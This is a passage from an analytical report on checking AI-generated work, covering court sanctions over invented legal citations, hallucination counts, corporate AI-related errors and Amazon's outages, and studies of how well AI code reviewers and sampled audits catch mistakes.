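Court orders and incident reports, unlike survey answers, start with a known error and trace it back to a missed check. Courts provide the most detailed accounts because judges can order lawyers to explain how a false citation got into a filing.

### Five invented cases in a prison lawsuit

In May 2025, the law firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, a former head of Alabama's prisons, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Its lawyers filed two motions that cited five cases ChatGPT had invented. According to Legal AI Governance, a site that catalogues such incidents, Matthew Reeves, a partner, had used ChatGPT for legal research without verifying the citations.

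The firm had had rules against this since June 2023, when its policy began requiring written approval and independent verification for lawyers' use of AI. Artigliere (2025), in *When AI Policies Fail*, adds that the firm had an AI committee and had received more than $40 million from the client since 2020, so it didn't lack resources.

Checking the citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* would not have taken long. According to the judge's order, the court allowed the lawyers to exceed the page limit for one of the motions at 12:39 p.m. on May 12, and they filed it at 4:21 p.m. Three days later, Johnson's side told the court about the apparently fabricated citations. Looking up a case in a free database to see whether it exists takes perhaps a minute. The lawyers couldn't have known which citations were false, so they would have had to check them all, but even 30 lookups would have taken only half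 an hour.

Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded three of the lawyers and removed them from the case. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that they also had to send her order to all their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their other cases. She didn't sanction the firm, because she found it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. The client lost three of its lawyers partway through the case, and the other side and the court had to spend time on citations instead of the lawsuit.

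In its response to the court, Butler Snow said that the "convenience" of AI had tempted its lawyers. Of Hollnagel's rules, "looks fine" probably comes closest to what happened. The case doesn't support premise 2, because half an hour of lookups would have caught all five errors, and the lawyers would probably still have kept much of the time AI saved them. Reading every cited case to see whether it supported the argument would have taken far longer, but it wasn't necessary for finding the five that didn't exist.

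### Five signatures on one brief

A patent case in Kansas shows how several reviewers can leave the checking to one another. Five lawyers signed briefs containing false citations and quotations for Lexos Media IP, a company suing the retailer Overstock. By December 2025, only one of them, Sandeep Seth, had admitted a role in the errors, according to a court order that Midwest Frontier AI quotes. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken the rule that makes lawyers responsible for what they sign.

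This looks like a case of "has been checked by someone else". Apparently none of the five lawyers who signed the brief had looked up the citations, but a reader could take their signatures to mean that all five had checked it. Butler Snow's motions also carried several signatures.

The Kansas case also comes closer to premise 4. *Who Checks the Citations?* lists it among cases in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not checking AI-generated citations carefully. A lawyer facing a fine may prefer blaming a deadline to admitting carelessness, so the explanation is weak evidence of motive. A court deadline also differs from a target for time saved with AI.

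The judge fined four of the lawyers a total of $12,000, according to The Law Reporters' *AI-generated ‘Hallucinations’ in Patent Case* (2026). Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* lists two fines of $3,000 and one of $1,000, which leaves $5,000 for Seth. Seth also had to report himself to disciplinary authorities, and one of the others had to describe to the court his procedures for keeping future filings accurate.

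Fines of this size give lawyers little reason to check. Suppose half an hour of lookups costs a lawyer $200 in lost time. A $1,000 fine makes the lookups worthwhile only if the chance of being fined for skipping them is at least 20%, and a $5,000 fine only if it is at least 4%. Disciplinary referrals, publicity and lost clients probably matter more. Manasco wrote that the Alabama case needed "more than a fine and reprimand", according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025).

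Seth said afterwards that firms shouldn't use AI for case research without strict policies on independent verification. Butler Snow had such a policy, and its lawyers didn't follow it.

### Did they know that AI invents cases?

Some people who file invented citations may not be trading thoroughness for speed. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the early court cases, lawyers repeatedly said they hadn't known AI could make things up, or had thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw. Lawyers don't normally check that a case they find on Westlaw exists. Someone who believes ChatGPT works the same way sees no reason to check either, so more time wouldn't help them, though a warning might.

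Ignorance has become a weaker excuse for lawyers since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several state bars told them to understand AI's limits before using it. Butler Snow's own policy makes that excuse implausible for its lawyers. Ignorance is much more plausible among people who represent themselves. They often don't know that AI can invent cases, according to *Who Checks the Citations?*, and they have no access to commercial legal databases. The claim about AI's business case doesn't apply to them, because they have no employer expecting a saving.

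Other lawyers may know that AI can invent cases but think it unlikely to happen to them. In the tests in *Who Checks the Citations?*, the best version of ChatGPT invented 1.23% of its citations. If the errors were independent, a lawyer who filed five briefs with ten of its citations each, all unchecked, would have a 54% chance of filing no false ones. After that, "normally OK, no need to check" would seem reasonable. GPT-5.1, a later model, invented 6.57%, which would reduce the chance to about 3%. A habit learned on one model can therefore be much riskier with another, even a newer one.

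Paying for a specialized tool may also give a lawyer a false sense of security. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up sources before answering.

### Counting the cases

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely used list of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very high.

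The decline may be smaller than it looks. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712. Adding the 2026 figures brings it to 2,102, which is 232 short of the current total. Charlotin probably found most of those 232 older cases later, which would mean the count for 2025 and earlier has grown by about a third. If the third-quarter figure for 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500.

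Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The pattern is similar in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), where 64% of entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each had prepared with AI.

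The same gap makes it impossible to tell from a list of failures how risky it is to skip a check. We can learn from the cases how an error got through, but not how many unchecked drafts did no harm. Suppose people skip the check on 90% of drafts. Out of 100,000 drafts, 90,000 are unchecked and lead to 90 failures, while 10,000 are checked and lead to 10. The failure rate is 0.1% either way, so the check made no difference. Yet skipping it would look dangerous in a list of the 100 failures, because 90 of them came from unchecked drafts.

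The lists also favour errors that are easy to find. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Hicks describes four kinds of mistake, and most of them are harder to catch than a nonexistent case:

| Mistake in an AI-written brief | What catches it |
| --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | A free citation lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
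| A later decision has overturned the case | A database that tracks how courts have treated it |
| The argument gives away a point the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

An opponent can detect a nonexistent case with the same quick lookup that the lawyer skipped. The other three mistakes are less likely to appear on any list because they take more work or knowledge to find. The known cases therefore overrepresent errors that a short check would have caught, and make skipped reviews look more careless than they typically are. The verification-value paradox is about skipping a full reading of 25 cases, which is a different decision from skipping a few lookups.

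Researchers can partly avoid this problem by checking everything instead of waiting for complaints. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations had appeared in 2025. Preprint servers and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Courts may catch a larger share, since opposing lawyers have a reason to look, but nobody has done a comparable audit of court filings.

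### Consulting firms and their refunds

A consulting client normally has no opposing party to check the report. In 2025, Deloitte had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with mistakes that AI had allegedly generated, a case Yuvaraj cites as a warning to lawyers. Deloitte was responsible for checking the report, but the government bore some of the consequences of the errors Deloitte missed.

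The refund made the firm bear some of the loss it caused, which weakens premise 5 a little. But a partial refund is less than the fee, and a government that acts on a wrong finding can lose many times the fee.

KPMG had a similar embarrassment in June 2026. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes one of the firm's reports on AI as full of AI hallucinations. KPMG had earlier helped produce the survey in which 66% of employees who used AI admitted relying on its output without evaluating it. Ignorance of the problem is therefore a poor explanation for the errors, although the people who wrote the later report may never have read the survey.

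### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

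In a statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the company also denied the sign-off rule to Fortune.

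Two other details qualify Amazon's denial. Roytburg reports that an early draft of a document for the company's meeting about the outages listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites a Business Insider report that Amazon was adding "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 important systems. If the friction applied to every change there, with or without AI, both this report and Amazon's denial could be true.

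By Amazon's account, the AI gave advice that the engineer should have checked. Looking up the wiki page's date might have taken a minute, but finding the current procedure could have meant waiting for another team to reply. The engineer was probably applying the "normally OK" rule, since engineers follow internal instructions all day. This shortcut would have looked like ordinary competence if the page had been up to date, but after an outage, hindsight makes it look like negligence.

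Amazon argues that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems were at fault for letting one engineer's error spread so widely. The bad advice and the weak containment probably both mattered. Better containment would make thorough checking less important, because each missed error would do less damage. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that the company gave a similar explanation for a disruption at its cloud business in December 2025, blaming misconfigured access controls, which could have caused trouble with any tool.

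Amazon also had a business case of the kind described in premise 3. Roytburg reports that the company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and that its chief executive had predicted in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let it employ fewer people. He later attributed the October cuts to company culture. The public accounts do not show that the engineer was short of time or that the cuts had weakened review, so the case is at most consistent with premise 4.

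### Does the caution last?

Some people don't check their next draft carefully even after being caught submitting unchecked AI work. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, 2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief containing *more* fake cases. These two corrections attracted attention because they were so bad, and most are probably better.

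Organizations tend to respond to failures with new procedures. One firm in Chen and Stratton's study, for example, required senior approval after its outages. Courts have also added checks on their own work. Wingate, a federal judge, replaced one of his orders three days after issuing it in July 2025. In a letter about AI in the judiciary, he explains that his law clerks verify the results of a citation checker that uses AI.

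Amazon described its safety practices as temporary from the start, and it is unclear whether any of them outlasted the 90 days. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company revised its software engineering guidelines in November 2026 to emphasize results for customers over how much engineers use AI. This could reduce the pressure to generate code for its own sake. Bishop also reports that an Amazon team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week, so the company still values speed.

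A firm that tightens review after an unusually bad week will probably see fewer failures afterwards, even if the new checks do nothing, because most weeks are better than that one. Serious outages are also too rare for managers to judge the checks after only 90 days. A firm that averages one outage every 90 days has a 37% chance of having none in the next 90, if outages occur independently. After a quiet period, managers could conclude that the new checks worked and should stay, or that the danger has passed and the checks are no longer worth the time.

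Meta openly let low-risk code changes skip human review because people could no longer read them all, and it can count how many of those changes it later reverses. A law firm has no such measure, because nobody tells it about the false citations that both the other side and the judge missed. It could estimate how many there are by checking the citations in a random sample of its old filings.

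## Tests of ways to check more for less effort

Several methods can ease the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, so that saving time means missing fewer errors than it otherwise would. A reviewer who cuts her check from 20 minutes to 10 normally finds fewer errors, but if each figure in the draft links to its source, she may find as many in 10 minutes as she used to in 20. A law firm can check a random sample of its old filings and learn something about all of them with a fraction of the work. Organizations can also hand some of the checking to AI, or limit how many drafts reach the reviewers.

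### Drafts that show where to look

*The Checking Problem* measured how much of an AI tool's output a reviewer could safely skip. It tested four AI models in three setups on six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling an account balance. In the plain setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no answer. In the third, the model did all this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it.

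A reviewer with confidence ratings can start with the lowest-rated items and stop when the ratings reach a threshold. The study used half of the cases to set a threshold meant to leave at most 1% of items wrong, then tested it on the other half.

| Setup | Output a person must review | Configurations that stayed within the 1% limit | Average running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
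| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

In the 40-minute task example, reviewing 49% of the draft would cut the check from 35 minutes to about 17 if checking time fell in proportion. The worker would save 18 minutes instead of none.

Both setups exceeded the error limit in some configurations, and they differed by only one configuration in 20, so the study's conclusion that only the self-checking setup broke the limit is too strong. The case against self-checking is that it took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup but reduced review only slightly further and didn't detectably improve accuracy.

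The confidence ratings were also weak. On a scale where 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation of right from wrong, they averaged 0.63 in the second setup. For summaries of real company filings the average was 0.52, so a reviewer who skipped the confident statements would have skipped almost at random. The plain setup's 100% is partly a result of the method, because without ratings a reviewer has nothing to sort by. Every model extracted the fund terms correctly every time, even in the plain setup, so a firm that had audited enough of those extractions could have skipped most checks without any ratings.

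Citations help in a different way, because a program can search the source for each quoted passage. In the second setup, about 7% of the cited passages didn't appear in the document. A person still has to judge whether a genuine passage supports the statement.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on every internal pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss some bugs to avoid false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. By their formula, a comment is worth making only if the expected saving from catching a real bug exceeds the time to check the comment plus the expected damage from a false alarm. If a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does damage equivalent to 10 minutes, the reviewer should comment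 only when the probability that the bug is real is above about 21%.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. These figures suggest many comments were useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

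To test AI reviewers on known bugs, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that somebody later fixed. The best AI reviewer named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from a best of 47.7% five months earlier. A review took about 10 minutes and cost about $3 in computing.

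The researchers chose the cases so that people had caught half of these bugs before merging and missed the other half. The AI found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which is the more informative result. Together, people and the AI found 82.1% of the bugs. The AI did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Its results fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where such bugs were more common.

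Across the models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of cases and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Code that looks fine can mislead AI reviewers too. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

Detection rates were much lower in other tests. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest systems detected about a third of known defects, while Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at files of instructions for coding agents working on a project. Two of the AI products it tested raised only 3% to 4% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. One praised a file for avoiding an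 old directory, though a human reviewer had flagged that the directory never existed. Human comments are a noisy standard because they include matters of taste, but the spread in results shows that a detection rate for one kind of work does little to predict the rate for another.

A reviewer that finds more bugs doesn't necessarily save time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI reviews found more minor problems, but they didn't find a larger number of serious ones or finish faster. This fits the survey in which developers who used AI for review found the volume no easier to handle. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the gap to unhelpful AI comments, though people may also have chosen not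 to review the least promising pull requests.

### Paying for a more thorough AI review

AI reviewers also trade thoroughness for efficiency, and their users can adjust the balance. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 90 code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a manual recheck showed that 55 of the changes were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort.

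| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Suppose that one in six changes is wrong, which is about the rate among AI-written changes of this kind, and that the reviewer rejects 9% of the correct ones, the average in the experiment. If people merged every change that Opus accepted at high effort, about 9% of the merged changes would be wrong instead of 17%. That improvement costs about 15 cents per review, but a team that stopped reading the accepted changes would still merge many errors.

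True performance may be better than measured because the standard was strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those cases, the experiment no longer clearly shows that more effort helps.

### When the reviewer resembles the author

An AI reviewer may share the misunderstandings of the AI that wrote the draft. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how this lets errors pass tests. For example, an agent asked to make vouchers valid "until 1 May" might assume that this excludes 1 May. It then writes code that rejects vouchers on that day and a test that confirms the rejection. The code passes the test, although the shop meant to include 1 May. A second agent that reads the code before writing its own tests can pick up the same assumption.

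*The Checking Problem* ran into a similar difficulty by accident. One of its answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. Every automated check passed, and the error was discovered only because a result looked implausible.

OpenAI's reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in code written by people. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, or Codex's bugs may be harder to find. To separate these explanations, researchers have compared reviews by the model that wrote the code with reviews by a different model.

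*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then had each model review and rewrite the solutions without running them.

| Writer | Correct without review | After Claude's review | After Codex's review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own solutions by 13 points when it reviewed them, but its review of Claude's solutions fixed 3 and broke 13. The reviewer's skill seems to matter more here than whether its blind spots differ from the writer's. Having Codex draft and Claude review cost twice as much as having Claude write the solutions alone, and the result was no better. Lijo found the same when a stronger model checked a weaker one's briefs.

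Using two different models may still help when both are capable reviewers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Some of Song's records are unverified, and a program decided which review comments matched which errors.

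The remaining evidence is divided on whether reviewing with different models helps. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as judges and found that their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks, which favours mixing them. But when Yang and colleagues pooled three reviews, using three different models did no better than using one model three times. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models accepted proven corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written them. So when self-review fails, the cause is more likely to be a gap in the model's knowledge than a bias toward its own work.

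*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding AI judges can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer when the judges share blind spots. Suppose a type of mistake fools each judge 60% of the time. A majority vote of three judges then accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five accepts it 68% of the time. Requiring all three judges to approve would lower the acceptance rate to 22%, but they would also reject more good work.

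### How many clean drafts justify skipping the check

A reviewer who knows that errors are rare enough can skip the check. In the search model, the threshold *q*† was an error rate of 0.85%. But nobody knows a new tool's error rate, so someone has to estimate it from thoroughly checked drafts.

Suppose the true error rate is *q*. If errors are independent, the chance that *k* drafts in a row contain none is (1 − *q*)^*k*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *q*, the firm needs enough clean drafts that such a run would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were really *q*:

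(1 − *q*)^*k* ≤ 0.05, so *k* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

| Error rate to rule out | Clean drafts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These audits needn't be extra work, since a careful firm would have checked its first 352 drafts anyway and only has to record the results. But the audits have to be thorough. If they catch only 63% of errors, as a 5-minute check does in the search model, finding no errors in 352 drafts shows only that the error rate is below about 1.35%.

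The rule is also hard to satisfy. A tool with half the permitted error rate would produce 352 drafts without an error only about 22% of the time. If the auditors find one error, they need to check about 560 drafts in total to support the same conclusion.

When the stakes are lower, fewer clean audits are needed to justify skipping a full check. In Lijo's experiment with AI-written financial briefs, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error, so about 67 clean audits would have justified skipping it. All 140 of his briefs were clean, which puts the error rate below about 2.1% if the briefs are treated as independent. That assumption is generous because they covered only 20 sets of company filings.

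A model update restarts the count because the earlier clean drafts are evidence about the old model. In the study of invented citations described earlier, a newer version of ChatGPT had a much higher rate than an older one. An update can also weaken the checks. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, wrong answers from stronger models get past fixed checks more often, so firms should measure their checkers again too. A firm that produces 100 drafts a month needs three and a half months to collect 352, and may well have a new model by then. It could rerun the audited tasks on the new model, where checking the results is quick for figures with known answers but not for legal arguments.

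The count also applies to only one kind of task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving agents more authority over one class of action at a time, without using evidence from one class to justify authority over another. For example, three hundred clean changes to a website's wording are not evidence that an agent's changes to the site's payment system will be clean.

### The bar association's rule for testing tools

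The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, a 2024 ethics opinion, lets lawyers check an AI tool's output less after testing the tool. In its example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts first tests the tool on a smaller set. If those summaries are accurate, she may not need to read all the contracts herself.

The opinion doesn't specify how large the test should be. Suppose she has 500 contracts, draws 20 at random and finds every summary correct. At 95% confidence, up to 68 of the 500 summaries could still be wrong. To show that fewer than five are wrong, she would need to check about 225 without finding an error. Whether 20 is enough depends on how much a missed clause could harm her client.

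National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) objects that the example ignores this risk and doesn't consider whether the test set is representative. It also objects that the opinion calls AI tools "a rapidly moving target" yet lets lawyers rely on past experience with them. A vendor might change the model, or the software that reads the documents, between the test and the real work. These are good reasons to repeat tests, but not to abandon them. The article accepts relying on recent tests on the same kind of document for a first pass, and says verification should depend on risk.

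*From Process to Evidence* raises a deeper objection, that each legal document is distinct, so a judgment about one doesn't carry over to the next. This is convincing for briefs on unrelated questions, but less so for 500 similar contracts, where a random sample does represent the rest. Sampling even helps with omissions, because a lawyer who doesn't have time to redo the research for every document may have time to redo it for one in twenty.

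### Auditing the drafts that skip review

Some drafts need a full check regardless of the tool's average error rate. Yang and colleagues recommend spending more effort on large or mixed code changes, and Hollnagel similarly advises being thorough at critical handovers. Meta's automatic merging already sorts changes by estimated risk. But such systems produce no evidence about unchecked drafts unless someone also audits a random sample of them.

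A firm that audits only a small share of drafts will be slow to detect problems. If it audits one low-risk draft in ten, on average nine faulty drafts go out before the auditors see a faulty one, whatever the error rate. This is acceptable if the fault is a wrong colour on a slide, but not if it is a wrong dose in a letter. The firm should therefore choose the audited share according to how much harm the missed errors would do, and go back to checking every draft after a model update until the new model has a track record.

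### Fewer drafts in the queue

Limiting submissions gives reviewers fewer checks to do, though each takes as long as before. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes two software projects that received large numbers of AI-written contributions. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. Pi automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while.

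A modest limit can greatly shorten waits for an overloaded team. In the queueing example, cutting arrivals from 1.1 tasks an hour to 0.9 shortens the average wait from almost 14 hours to about 3. Long queues also waste review effort, because the rest of the code changes while pull requests wait, and old ones may no longer fit.

A limit on submissions works only if it restricts the people who cause the load, and a simple cap may not. Suppose a website that publishes research papers limits each submitter to two a month. The limit affects only people who would have submitted three or more, and they may be able to have co-authors submit the extra papers. If AI also leads more people to write papers, the total could keep rising despite the cap.

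Pi's rule is stricter, but it turns away good work from strangers, who then have no easy way to earn the maintainers' trust. A company has less of a problem with strangers and could instead limit how many unreviewed pull requests each developer can have open. Developers would then have a reason to read their agents' code before submitting it, although the agents would sometimes be idle.

### Who keeps the time

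When checking gets faster, the number of escaped errors depends on how people use the time saved. Take the worker in the search model whose drafts contain an error 10% of the time, and suppose a new tool halves the average time it takes her to find one. The table gives three ways to use the improvement.

| Use of the faster checking | Minutes of checking per task | Tasks per day | Errors escaping in 100 days |
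| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new tool | 12.3 | 26 | 22 |
| All of the time goes to deeper checks | 12.3 | 26 | 2 |
| The worker checks for the time that minimizes total losses | 7.9 | 35 | 15 |
| All of the time goes to more output, at the old error rate per task | 6.2 | 40 | 34 |

If an escaped error wastes ten hours, checking for 7.9 minutes loses the least time overall. The deepest check, at 12.3 minutes, is justified only if errors do more harm than that. But in the last row, the same tool leads to 50% more errors than before, even though each task is just as reliable.

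Ronacher compares this to the British textile industry, where faster weaving created a shortage of yarn and faster spinning then increased the demand for cotton. Each improvement raised output until the next step couldn't keep up. The maintainers of a project like Pi can choose not to use faster reviews to produce more, because they decide how many pull requests to accept, but an employee usually doesn't have that choice. If her manager has already counted on the time saved by shorter reviews, she will spend it on the next draft.
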